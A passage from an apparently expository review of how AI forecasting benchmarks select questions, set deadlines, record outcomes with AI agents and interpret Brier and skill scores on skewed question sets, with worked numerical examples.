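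The filter would then be partly responsible for the low share of Yes answers, making that share weaker evidence than it appears of how often announced or expected events happen. But a lean of 8 to 13 points couldn't fully explain the low share. Even if the judge had given every question exactly a 50% chance, between 37% and 42% would have resolved Yes. Slow institutions and questions outside the ideal range would have to explain the rest.

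The models' lean could also be smaller on other questions than on this set. As in the invented example, the filter could select events that models tend to overestimate. A developer who lowered every forecast by ten points to correct for the lean would improve the model's score on this test, but might make it worse at forecasting in general.

Some evidence suggests that models share such errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three overestimated the chance of Yes, by 12, 7 and 14 points on average. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier work.

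The correlation overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes were the same for every model. If one forecaster answered 40% to every question and another answered 60%, their errors would be perfectly correlated. The models' shared lean toward Yes is better evidence that they are alike, but these are older models that answered without searching. A forecaster who knows little and stays close to 50% will also seem to lean toward Yes on any set of questions where most answers are No.

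To test the inference directly, Bosse and colleagues would need outcomes for some of the candidate questions they rejected. If the models' lean were much smaller on those questions, the filter would be a likely cause of the lean.

### Dropping what a model already gets right

Another way to make a test harder is to give the questions to a model and keep only those it gets wrong. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) studied this method on ordinary language tests and found that the ranking of models depended on which model did the filtering. Models built on the same base as the filtering model never rose in the ranking. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that such a filter can leave a test with no questions on skills the filtering model has already mastered.

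The damage would be worse in forecasting, because a good forecast can still turn out wrong. Suppose a model correctly forecasts an 80% chance for each of 100 events. About 80 of them happen, and the tester drops those questions because the model got them right. The remaining 20 or so all have the answer No. The model's Brier score on them is 0.64, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The filter has kept only the questions where the model was unlucky, and any other forecaster who knew the true chances would score equally badly on them.

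A filter based on the forecast alone avoids this problem. The cut at 2% and 98% that Bosse and colleagues considered would not have used the outcomes, but it could still favour or penalise the model used for the filtering. If that model's near-certain forecasts are reliable, dropping those questions removes an advantage it has over models with less extreme forecasts. The cut would instead help an overconfident model by removing some of its worst errors. For example, if the model gives 1% to events that happen 10% of the time, this adds an average of 0.0081 to its Brier score on each such question, and the filter would remove that penalty.

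### Keeping what an agent can look up

To remove questions with no clear answer from the test set in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak and colleagues kept only the 85% of the original 1,000 that the model grok-4.1-fast could answer with web search after the event. A failed search is a reasonable sign that a question has no clear answer, but it can also happen because hardly anyone reported the event. The 150 rejected questions were probably a mixture of flawed questions and sound ones about obscure events.

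With yes/no questions, a filter like this could also change the base rate. Events that happen are usually reported, but there may be no report confirming that an obscure event didn't happen. Suppose 30 of 100 questions about obscure events resolve Yes, and an agent can confirm 90% of the Yes answers but only 60% of the No answers. Then 27 Yes questions and 42 No questions pass the filter, and the share of Yes answers rises from 30% to 39%.

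FutureSearch's resolvability verifier runs before the outcome exists, so it doesn't select on the answer, but it still favours some subjects over others. The verifier had to assess whether a person could find the answer within ten minutes, and whether an agent with its own tools could open the source. A question about a figure in a poorly designed government database would be unlikely to pass, however important the figure.

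Wang and colleagues describe a much more drastic filter in Hindcast, a backtest that replays prediction markets using Reddit posts. The filter keeps only markets where posts written before the close strongly supported the side that later won. Sport and trading make up about half of the set because Reddit users discuss them so much.

This filter guarantees that the evidence points to the right answer. Suppose Reddit comments strongly favour one side in each of 100 markets, and that side wins in 75. A forecaster who always gives the favoured side a 100% chance would get an average Brier score of 0.25 across all 100, no better than answering 50% every time. On the 75 that remain after filtering, the same forecaster would get a perfect score of 0.

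Questions on which the public evidence is misleading are an important part of forecasting. On about a quarter of FABENCH's questions, the models' average Brier score was worse than that of a constant 50% forecast, both with and without search. Wang and colleagues traced some of these failures to a public consensus that proved wrong. For example, all the published box-office forecasts overestimated one film's opening, and searching led the models to the same mistake. A filter like Hindcast's would tend to remove these questions.

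### Requiring public interest

Public interest is one of the seven criteria in Dai and colleagues' filter. Others apply a similar requirement at different stages. Wang and colleagues look for events that many people follow, such as the earnings of very large companies and the decisions of major central banks. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains forecasting models on questions about the next day. One of the system's three filters removes questions that don't concern a meaningful real-world outcome.

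News coverage already selects for salient events, and such a requirement selects for them again. Whether this is a bias depends on the target population. If a tester wants to know how well models predict events that many people follow, the requirement helps to define the population. But if the conclusion is supposed to cover a company's questions about its own suppliers, it removes most of the relevant evidence.

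A public-interest criterion is also hard to apply consistently. Daily Oracle's question about a body in a Detroit trash can passed the filter, so it must have received at least one of the two points for public interest. FABENCH took its Polymarket questions from a search for trending topics but set no minimum trading volume. Volume per question ranged from $732 to $40.5 million, with a median of about $10,400, so some of these markets had few followers.

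FutureWorld also has a safety filter that removes sensitive or harmful content. This is sensible for questions that the public will see, but a model that filters strictly could easily reject questions about terrorism, epidemics or war, subjects on which governments badly want good forecasts. Han and colleagues do not report which subjects their filters removed.

After filtering, FutureWorld has about 2,047 questions on an average day and draws 500 of them to balance subjects and reduce repetition. The draw also changes the mix of questions, but the tester can largely correct for this by weighting the results. For example, if the draw keeps one in ten sports questions and one in two health questions, each sports question can count five times as much as each health question in the average. Weighting can't restore subjects that the earlier filters removed completely.

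### Writers, judges and forecasters from one family

Testers often use models from the same developer to write, judge and answer questions. Two studies of non-forecasting tests found that models do better on tests they wrote themselves.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and compared the models' scores on these tests with their scores on human-written ones. They expressed each model's score as a percentage of the group's average. This percentage was about 10 points higher on a model's own mathematics test than on the human-written one, and about 6 points higher for general knowledge.

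Most of this advantage came from wrong answers in the answer key. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and then gets credit for it. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in general knowledge to this effect. The rest came from the model's choice of topics and writing style.

The answers in a forecasting test come from events, so the largest part of this advantage should mostly disappear unless a related model also records the outcomes. The separate estimates for topic and style add up to about 4.5% in mathematics and 1.4% in general knowledge.

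*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three models translated them into English. When each model also graded the translations, it ranked itself first. When a separate program graded them, writing the texts improved a model's average rank by only 0.09 to 0.24 of a place. Xu and colleagues also say the models' writing habits are much less distinctive in widely used languages. An English forecasting question is therefore unlikely to give its writer a large advantage through style.

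Filtering for difficulty could have the opposite effect. In the invented example, the forecaster that shared the judge's mistakes had a Brier score of 0.250, worse than the equally skilled forecaster's 0.186. A model family could gain a little from familiar topics and wording but lose more because the filter selects the questions that the family misjudges. Neither study measured this, because neither looked at forecasting or at questions selected for uncertainty.

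The published rankings don't settle whether writing or filtering the questions affects a model's own ranking. GPT-4 wrote most of Daily Oracle's questions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on them, so there is no sign that GPT-4 gained a large advantage from writing them. Bosse and colleagues do not say which model wrote and verified their questions. It can't have been Gemini 3 Pro, which came out after they had finished writing the questions, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both available. If one of those two filtered the questions, the filtering may have exaggerated Gemini 3 Pro's lead, although a newer model would probably have done better anyway.

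Using different model families for different tasks, as OpenForesight does, is a natural precaution. FABENCH's reviewer came from the same family as its writer. However, Wang and colleagues' reviewer rejected few questions. The release included 254 of the 292 candidates, and seven of the other 38 were left out because their outcomes were still unsettled.

When a better model writes the questions, the judge also has fewer to reject. For a small validation set, Chandak and colleagues replaced DeepSeek V3 with the more capable o4-mini-high, at about ten times the cost. About 41% of the articles then produced a usable question, compared with 25% for the main set before older questions were removed.

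In the invented example, a second judge could be added, with an event included only if both judges consider it a toss-up. If their mistakes are unrelated, the set contains 81 real toss-ups and only nine unlikely events, and 46% of the answers are Yes. If the second judge makes the same mistakes as the first, the set still has 90 real toss-ups and 90 unlikely events. A judge from another developer helps only to the extent that its mistakes are different, and Spiro's results suggest that models from different developers share at least some mistakes.

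## Setting deadlines and recording outcomes

A question that passes every filter still needs a deadline and a recorded outcome before anyone can score forecasts on it. Most testers choose deadlines days or weeks away, which affects both the subjects a test can cover and how difficult it looks.

### Why testers choose short horizons

Waiting for outcomes in a live test also slows down work on improving a forecasting system. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes this as a slow feedback loop of days or weeks. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) adds that outcomes often take months, which makes training on them slow. Bosse and colleagues list timely answers as a primary quality of a good question set and a variety of horizons as a secondary one.

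A backtest avoids the wait for outcomes, but its questions can only cover the period between the model's cutoff and the day of the test. Paleka and colleagues show that this period is getting shorter, because developers release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them sooner. If a model's knowledge ends in March and the tester runs it in September, no forecast can extend more than six months ahead.

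Because the window is so short, an error of a few months in the cutoff matters a lot. FutureSearch therefore measured where Claude Opus 5's knowledge ends by asking it about events that are hard to guess, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby in May 2026. The model got none of the five May events right and also missed April's Masters winner, which put the end of its knowledge at around March. FutureSearch didn't rely on models' own statements of their cutoffs, because two of three models gave dates that were months off and the third gave no answer.

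Filtering human-written questions can have the opposite effect. Researchers often drop questions that attracted few forecasters. On Manifold, more than half of the questions that resolved each month in late 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters. Paleka and colleagues point out that this filter tends to remove questions that resolve quickly, since people have little time to find them.

### From one day to ten years

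FutureWorld has the shortest horizon of the large tests. Its system collects events from 72 websites and uses templates to turn them into yes/no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F. At 8 pm each day, Han and colleagues give a model questions that should have answers the next day. At 8:30 the following evening, the system looks up the answers and uses them to train the model. A separate daily test has up to 50 questions in several formats.

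FutureX runs weekly, using an automated system to gather questions and later collect the answers (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *FutureX*). Forecasters submit on Wednesdays, according to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026), and the questions have four levels of difficulty. The hardest level, open-ended questions about volatile quantities, counts for 40% of the overall score. In *Futurex Online*, each question comes with the time when its answer should be available. *FutureX-Pro* (2026) extends the method to specialised subjects over similar horizons, including share prices a few trading days ahead and sales of products on the shopping site Temu a week ahead.

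The deadlines in the FutureSearch set fell within about ten weeks of the forecasters' research. *ForecastBench* has by far the widest range of deadlines. In its original design, forecasters had to make eight forecasts for each data-series question, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years ahead.

The table shows how much the horizon affects a score. The question is whether an event with a 10% chance of happening in any year, such as a policy change, will happen before the deadline. The last column gives the expected Brier score of a forecaster who knows the true chance.

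| Test | Time until the answer | Chance of the event | Perfect forecaster's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureWorld | About a day | 0.03% | 0.0003 |
| FutureX | About a week | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| FutureSearch | Up to ten weeks | Up to 2% | Up to 0.02 |
| *ForecastBench* (data series) | 7 days to 10 years | 0.2% to 65% | 0.002 to 0.24 |

Nearly every question about slow change has the trivial answer No when it covers only a day or a week. Testers with short horizons therefore need quantities that move a lot in a few days, such as temperatures, prices and sports scores. This tilts their tests toward certain subjects and makes it hard to include questions about whether a government will fall or a technology will spread.

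ForecastBench's long horizons haven't been much use yet, because the three-year forecasts from its first rounds in 2024 won't resolve until 2027, and the ten-year forecasts until 2034. All the data-series forecasts with known outcomes were for dates at most a year ahead.

### Whether short-horizon skill carries over

Scores can change within a few days. Wei and colleagues had AI agents forecast the same FutureWorld questions four days and one day before the answers were due. In four comparisons of 28 to 35 questions each, agents that kept no notes between attempts improved by 0.9 to 7.8 points on a 100-point scale. Improvement is expected as evidence accumulates, but these results don't show whether the agents that do best a day ahead would also do best a year ahead.

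The mix of short and long horizons in a test can change how models rank. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) compared models on both. On short horizons, a 30-billion-parameter model trained for the task scored 56.4, while the general-purpose model GLM-5.3 scored 48.9 (higher is better). On long horizons, GLM-5.3 led by 57.4 to 52.3. If the overall score is a plain average over tasks, the trained model scores higher than GLM-5.3 whenever short horizons make up more than about 40% of the test.

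*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Its test uses a computer strategy game in which AI players run empires. A language model reads a report on the game's state and forecasts quantities such as a player's treasury or territory at several later turns. Because the games are newly generated, no model can have seen the outcomes, and the researchers don't have to wait years for them.

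The researchers compared each model's accuracy with its general capability, measured by an index of scores on other tests. More capable models tended to forecast better at the shortest horizon (rank correlation +0.67) but worse at the longest (−0.42). The interval around the second figure, −0.72 to −0.02, only just excludes zero.

The same reversal appeared in weekly measles counts from US states between 1928 and 1962. Across 1,339 outbreak seasons, the correlation fell from +0.64 at two weeks ahead to −0.42 at 16 weeks ahead. More capable models were better at spotting the rapid growth at the start of an outbreak, but they projected it too far ahead. Their high-end estimates were far above the actual counts once the outbreak had peaked.

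The reversal seems to require fast growth that later breaks. When Merrill and colleagues generated artificial series with linear growth followed by a crash, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.61. Influenza, which overshoots less than measles, showed no reversal.

Models also saw most of these series without being told what the numbers described. When one sentence explained that the measles numbers described a communicable disease, the correlation 20 weeks ahead moved from −0.50 to −0.08. For COVID-19, naming the country and start date turned a negative correlation into a positive one. But naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models could identify the crises when asked. Ordinary forecasting questions name their subject, so the reversal is probably weaker on those questions than in the headline figures.

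The scoring method also matters. Merrill and colleagues asked for a range of possible values and used a score that, in effect, adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. On yes/no questions about the same games, more capable models did better even at long horizons, with a correlation of +0.45. For example, suppose weekly cases stand at 1,000 and later fall to 500. Two models that both gave a 70% chance of cases exceeding 1,000 would get the same Brier score, 0.49. If one model thought cases might reach 5,000 and the other 50,000, only a score that covers the whole range would penalise the second model for its larger error.

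This is mildly reassuring for ranking models on yes/no questions, but less so for judging how bad an epidemic could get. A set of short yes/no questions wouldn't reveal the problem.

Training on short horizons may make long-term forecasts worse. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies numerical models that predict a changing system step by step, using each prediction as input for the next. It proves that models trained on long horizons also predict well over short ones, whereas training on short horizons gives worse long-term predictions. Language models don't answer questions about 2030 this way, so the result is only suggestive. Still, Han and colleagues trained their models on next-day questions and tested them on a daily benchmark with next-day answers, so the improvement they found is not evidence of better forecasts for next year.

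### Questions that resolve early

A tester who wants longer horizons might take questions with distant deadlines and score only those that already have answers, which produces a severe bias. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about whether different events will happen within five years, and each event that hasn't yet happened has a 10% chance of happening in any given year.

| Years since the questions were written | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Share of Yes answers |
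|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 190 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 271 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 344 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 410 | 590 | 41% |

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about whether an event will happen within five years, and each event has a 10% chance of happening in any year if it hasn't happened already. A question can resolve Yes as soon as its event happens, but it can't resolve No until the five years are over. After one year, about 100 questions have resolved, all of them Yes, although the true five-year rate is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Statisticians call this censoring, because observation stops before the other outcomes are known.

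The bias reverses the ranking of forecasters. Someone who correctly gives every event a 41% chance has a Brier score of 0.35 on the first 100 answers, while someone who gives every event 90% has a score of 0.01. Once all the answers are in, their scores are 0.24 and 0.48.

Selecting every question that resolved during a certain period, no matter when people wrote it, doesn't reliably solve the problem. It works if writers have produced 1,000 such questions a year for at least five years. Each year's answers then include 410 Yes answers from five different batches and 590 No answers from the oldest batch, so 41% are Yes. But if the number of new questions doubles each year, recent batches dominate and about 83% of the year's answers are Yes. Fast-growing forecasting platforms could easily produce this pattern.

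An early answer can also be No. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have an answer by the time of a 2025 backtest only if she had died. A forecaster who knew the date of the test could therefore deduce that the answer was No without knowing anything about her health. Questions resolve early when something changes before the deadline, and the wording determines whether that change counts as Yes or No.

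Paleka and colleagues found such questions in two existing sets. Halawi and colleagues had selected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 without checking whether they could have stayed open longer. At least 3.8% of these had resolved early, including one that asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. In PROPHET, whose questions all resolved by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by then.

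These shares are large enough to matter. If an honest forecaster's Brier score on such questions were 0.35, as in the example, and a forecaster who made the deduction scored 0, the second forecaster's average over the whole set would be lower by 0.013 if such questions made up 3.8% of it, and by 0.035 if they made up 10%. For comparison, the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on FutureSearch's questions was 0.015. However, Paleka and colleagues did not show that any model had made the deduction. A model trained on such a set might also learn the deduction as a shortcut, because the answers to questions with distant deadlines nearly always report a change.

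### Keeping only questions that could have gone either way

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the tester could by now have confirmed every possible answer. For a question with a deadline, this usually means that the deadline has passed, regardless of when the answer became known. The question about Queen Elizabeth did not meet this condition in 2025 but has met it since April 2026, when she would have turned 100.

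In the example with 1,000 questions, none would qualify until the fifth year. If the tester had instead asked whether each event would happen within one year, all 1,000 would qualify after a year, with about 100 Yes answers and 900 No answers. ForecastBench similarly asks for a separate forecast for each of its eight dates, so the tester can score the one-year forecast without waiting for the ten-year one.

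The repair worsens the bias toward short horizons. If a test takes place six months after a model's cutoff, the repair removes every question whose deadline falls after the test, including those that have already resolved. A tester has to either accept a narrower target population or wait longer.

Until a platform question resolves, ForecastBench's original design scores each forecast by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast on the previous day. Every question then counts from the start, so questions that resolve early don't dominate the results. Karger and colleagues argue that this works because crowd forecasts tend to move toward the truth as the deadline approaches.

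This method measures how close a forecast is to the crowd's, not how accurate it is. If the crowd says c and the forecaster says f, the temporary score is (f − c)². For an event with a true chance p, even a perfect forecaster's final score will be p(1 − p) on average, and the temporary score leaves this out. If f, c and p are all 50%, the temporary score is 0 and the final score is 0.25. A model's average will therefore tend to get worse as questions resolve, even if its forecasts were perfect, so an average over mostly open questions isn't comparable with one over mostly resolved questions. Paleka and colleagues also object that a system can get an excellent temporary score by finding and copying the crowd's forecast.

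### Answers that arrive late

An answer may still be unavailable after the deadline. Over five days, Han and colleagues could not retrieve an answer at the scheduled time for an average of 35.65% of FutureWorld's training questions, or about 178 of each day's 500. Some websites had not yet published the result, and some events may have been postponed or cancelled. The system tries once and then discards the question. Han and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation because many answers might have become available later.

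Discarding questions whose answers arrive late changes the mix of subjects. Suppose half of the questions come from sources that publish 90% of their results by the next evening, such as weather stations and stock exchanges, and the other half come from sources that publish only 39% by then. About 64% of all questions get an answer in time, close to FutureWorld's rate, but the share from fast sources rises from half of the original questions to 70% of the answered ones.

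Postponements can also change the share of Yes answers. If the question is whether a launch will take place on Tuesday and the operator moves it to Friday, the correct answer is No. But a program that looks for a launch result on Tuesday evening may find nothing and discard the question. The set would then lose questions about delayed launches while keeping those about on-time ones.

FutureWorld's separate daily test waits a day longer before collecting answers, which helps. Wei and colleagues could score 216 of the roughly 250 questions released over five days in May 2026. FutureX-Pro similarly leaves out products with no recorded sales figure. If some of those products were no longer on sale, leaving them out would introduce the same survivorship bias that affects company questions, but over days.

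### How FutureSearch recorded its outcomes

FutureWorld can look up most answers with a program written for each source. This doesn't work for questions about court cases or diplomacy, so Bosse and colleagues had AI agents search the web and decide how each question resolved.

1. Three agents, all running Gemini 3 Pro, research the question separately. Two have the same instructions and one has different ones.
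2. If all three agree, their answer becomes the outcome.
3. If they disagree, a fourth agent running Claude Opus 4.5 decides. It can also annul the question, which means declaring that it has no valid answer and removing it.

The three agents disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions, or 8.7%. When two of the three agreed, Opus chose their answer 74% of the time. In total, 436 questions resolved Yes, 1,058 resolved No, and Opus annulled the other five. The Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any, because they tended to accept the short extracts on Google's results pages without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source.

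An expert forecaster then carefully worked out the answers to 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors in the recorded answers. Two answers, one Yes and one No, should have been the opposite, and two questions should have been annulled. After a small statistical adjustment for sample size, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, one because the US government shutdown had stopped collection of the necessary data and two because the sources they named did not publish the data they asked for. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus, and conclude that their system's questions are at least as good as human-written ones. The interval around their estimate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes Metaculus'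 rate, so the evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

The system also found few of the bad questions. If 3.9% of the set needed annulling, that would be about 58 questions, and the system annulled five. The other 53 or so would have stayed in the test with recorded answers when they should have been annulled.

Extra voters, like a second judge, help only if their mistakes differ. The two agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third on 100 to 102. So changing the instructions made the agents somewhat more independent, but all three ran on the same model. The tiebreaker can't correct a mistake that all three share because it isn't given questions on which they agree.

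Gemini 3 Pro recorded the outcomes and was also the best forecaster in the study, so it could have gained credit for repeating its own mistakes, as models did on the tests that Yuan and colleagues studied. In an extreme case, suppose the recorded answer is wrong on 2% of questions, and on those questions Gemini gave the wrong answer a 90% chance while GPT-5 gave it a 10% chance. Those questions would contribute 0.02 × (0.81 − 0.01), or 0.016, to Gemini's lead over GPT-5 in Brier score, which is about the size of the whole lead. The real effect is probably much smaller, because both models forecast from the same research and would often have been wrong together. Recording the outcomes again with agents from another developer would test this directly.

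### Proving that nothing happened

To resolve a question as No, someone usually has to establish that an event did not happen. This is easy for major events. If the United States had attacked Greenland, news outlets would have reported it, so the absence of news is good evidence that it didn't happen.

A lack of news coverage is weak evidence that an obscure event didn't happen. Few journalists would have reported the answers to two of FutureSearch's questions, for example. One was whether the European Union or Italy would formalise financing or publish a tender for an East African extension of an undersea cable. The other was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to its sanctions list under certain orders by the end of 2025. The Gemini agents got the Treasury question wrong. To check it properly, an agent has to search the sanctions database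 itself, and current agents often struggle with search forms, pages that load content after a click, and long PDF documents.

Resolving some questions also requires evidence of what a web page used to show. Bosse and colleagues asked whether the US transport department would list any new road-safety grants on its awards pages between 15 October and 31 December, and resolved the question in January. Depending on its instructions, Opus 4.5 either found archived copies of the pages from that period or determined that it couldn't verify the answer. Gemini 3 Pro checked the current page, found a "last updated" date in the right period and gave an answer.

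The direction of the bias depends on what the tester does when a search finds nothing. Suppose again that 30 of 100 questions about obscure events should resolve Yes, and that an agent can confirm 90% of the Yes answers and 60% of the No answers.

| When the agent can't confirm an answer | Questions kept | Share of Yes answers | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record No | 100 | 27% | 3 |
| Drop the question | 69 | 39% | 0 |
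| Find the true answer by hand | 100 | 30% | 0 |

Recording No by default when an outcome is unclear keeps all the questions but mislabels some events that did happen. Dropping the unclear questions makes the recorded outcomes more accurate but distorts the base rate more. It also removes the kind of question that matters to a compliance officer or a supplier, who often needs to know whether a technical decision will be made on time.

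Finding the answers by hand is the best solution, but it is slow. In FutureSearch's check, some questions took up to 55 minutes, even with AI assistance. A compromise would be to check by hand only the questions on which agents find no direct evidence either way.

### How wrong outcomes punish confidence

People make mistakes in recording outcomes too. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly settled markets wrongly or controversially, and that an earlier automated method of theirs had an error rate of 1–5%. Random errors of this size hardly affect the score of a forecaster who stays near 50%, but they hurt the score of one who is rightly confident.

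If each event in a set has a 0.1% chance of happening and the tester records the wrong answer on 2% of questions, about 2.1% of the recorded answers will be Yes, and nearly all of those will be errors. The table compares an honest forecast with a more cautious one. It includes the logarithmic score, another common measure, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the recorded answer. Lower is better for both scores.

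| Forecast | Brier score, correct outcomes | Brier score, 2% wrong | Log score, correct outcomes | Log score, 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (honest) | 0.0010 | 0.0209 | 0.008 | 0.146 |
| 2% (cautious) | 0.0014 | 0.0205 | 0.024 | 0.102 |

The honest forecast does better on both the Brier and logarithmic scores when outcomes are recorded correctly, but worse on both when some are wrong. The difference is tiny for the Brier score, which can't exceed 1 on any question. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, so a few wrong outcomes can dominate the average.

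Paleka and colleagues calculate how close to 0 or 1 a forecast should go when some outcomes are recorded wrongly. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a share η of outcomes is wrong, a forecaster gets the best expected logarithmic score by keeping every forecast between 2η/(1 + 2η) and one minus that value. With η at 2%, the limits are about 3.8% and 96.2%. These limits improve the expected score by less than 0.001, because few events in such a set are nearly certain.

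Errors in recorded outcomes have a larger effect when many questions have near-certain answers, as in ForecastBench's platform questions, where half of the market prices were within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If a developer tuned a model on questions like these using the logarithmic score, and 2% of the recorded outcomes were wrong, the model would learn to avoid forecasting 0.1% even when that was the right probability.

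## Reading a score from a skewed set

A Brier score is quick to compute from forecasts and recorded outcomes, but it is harder to interpret when the question set is skewed. The easiest skew to measure is in the share of Yes answers.

### What a constant forecast would score

A forecast that always gives the base rate b has a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 on an evenly split set and 0.0475 on a set with 5% Yes answers. A Brier score of 0.10 would therefore be excellent on the first set, but on the second it would be about twice as bad as answering 5% every time.

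Skill scores correct for this. The table gives them for the five models Bosse and colleagues tested, all released in 2025, relative to their question set's reference score of 0.207.

| Model | Brier score | Skill score | 95% interval for skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 35% | 29–41% |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 28% | 24–32% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 25% | 21–29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 20% | 15–25% |
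| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 13% | 8–19% |

A skill score corrects for the base rate but not for how predictable the individual events were. GPT-6 Astra's lower skill score on FABENCH, about 27%, therefore does not show that this 2026 model forecasts worse than Gemini 3 Pro.

The reference forecast also has an unfair advantage because it uses the share of Yes answers, 29.2%, which nobody knew in October 2025. If b is that share, a constant forecast of c scores b(1 − b) + (c − b)². A constant forecast of 40%, close to the models' average forecast, would have scored 0.218. Gemini 3 Pro's skill score is 39% against that forecast and 46% against a constant 50%, so a skill score means little unless the tester states the reference.

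Some models fail to beat a simple reference forecast. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models Polymarket questions without letting them search. On about 1,500 questions that resolved from mid-2025 onward, the base-rate forecast scored 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, for skill scores of 11% to 15%, and a small Qwen model from 2024 scored 0.234, worse than the reference. The Claude results may overstate their skill, because the paper lists knowledge cutoffs of August 2025 and January 2026 for two of those models, which could have learned some of the answers in training.

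### Skill that comes from sorting questions

A single base rate is a weak reference when a set mixes different kinds of question. Paleka and colleagues describe a set with 50 coin-flip questions, each with a 50% chance of Yes, and 50 questions about rare events, each with a 5% chance. The overall base rate is 27.5%, which gives a reference score of 0.199. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds apart, and answers 50% for coin flips and 5% for rare events, scores 0.149. This forecaster cannot tell one coin-flip question from another, yet has a skill score of 25%, as high as GPT-5 Mini's on FutureSearch's questions.

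Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the usual methods for splitting the Brier score into calibration and other parts suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and do not carry over easily to tournaments with many topics and horizons. A tester can compute a separate skill score for each kind of question, using that kind's base rate, and the forecaster above would then get zero on both. But each kind needs enough questions. FutureSearch's set has only 29 on elections and other votes, and a base rate of 30% estimated from 29 independent questions has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points.

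Paleka and colleagues use their mixed set to compare two specialists. One predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% to the coin-flip questions. The other knows only the base rate of the rare events but has some insight into the coin-flip questions, which lowers its score on those questions from 0.25 to 0.15.

| Forecaster | Rare events | Coin-flip questions | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
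| Perfect on rare events | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Modest gains on coin flips | 0.0475 | 0.15 | 0.099 |

The second forecaster wins comfortably, even though an insurer or a disaster agency would much rather hire the first. Predicting rare events perfectly can improve the score by at most 0.0475 per question, because answering 5% already scores so well. The first forecaster would win only if rare events made up more than about 68% of the set.

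The two forecasters are closer on the logarithmic score. If the second forecaster's insight produces well-calibrated answers of 82% or 18% to each coin-flip question, the average logarithmic scores are 0.347 for the first forecaster and 0.338 for the second. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together, because each weights performance differently.

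Calibration alone can be misleading on rare events. In another of their examples, 100 cardinals enter a conclave, with one question about each becoming pope. A forecaster who answers 1% every time is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the other 95 cardinals 0.5% each, and one of the front-runners wins. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, since one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but has a better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

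### Balancing the answers

Testers who report accuracy often want equal numbers of Yes and No answers. On FutureSearch's set, a program that always answered No would be right 71% of the time, which looks respectable. Discarding No questions at random until half the answers are Yes would lower its accuracy to 50%.

Balancing the set by keeping every Yes question but only 436 of the 1,058 No questions would leave 872 of the 1,494 questions with a Yes or No answer. The margin of error would grow by about 31% if scores on the remaining questions varied as much as before. The right forecasts would also change, because the odds of Yes would be about 2.4 times as high.

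| Correct forecast on the full set | Correct forecast on the balanced set |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 30% | 51% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 70% | 85% |

A well-calibrated forecaster who does not know about the balancing will therefore seem to lean toward No. Balancing will lower the score less, and may even raise it, for a forecaster who overestimates the chance of Yes, as all five of FutureSearch's models did on average. A model tuned on the balanced set would learn to inflate its forecasts and do worse on questions in their original proportions. Balancing is still useful for some diagnostic tests, such as the DeBERTa test for shortcuts.

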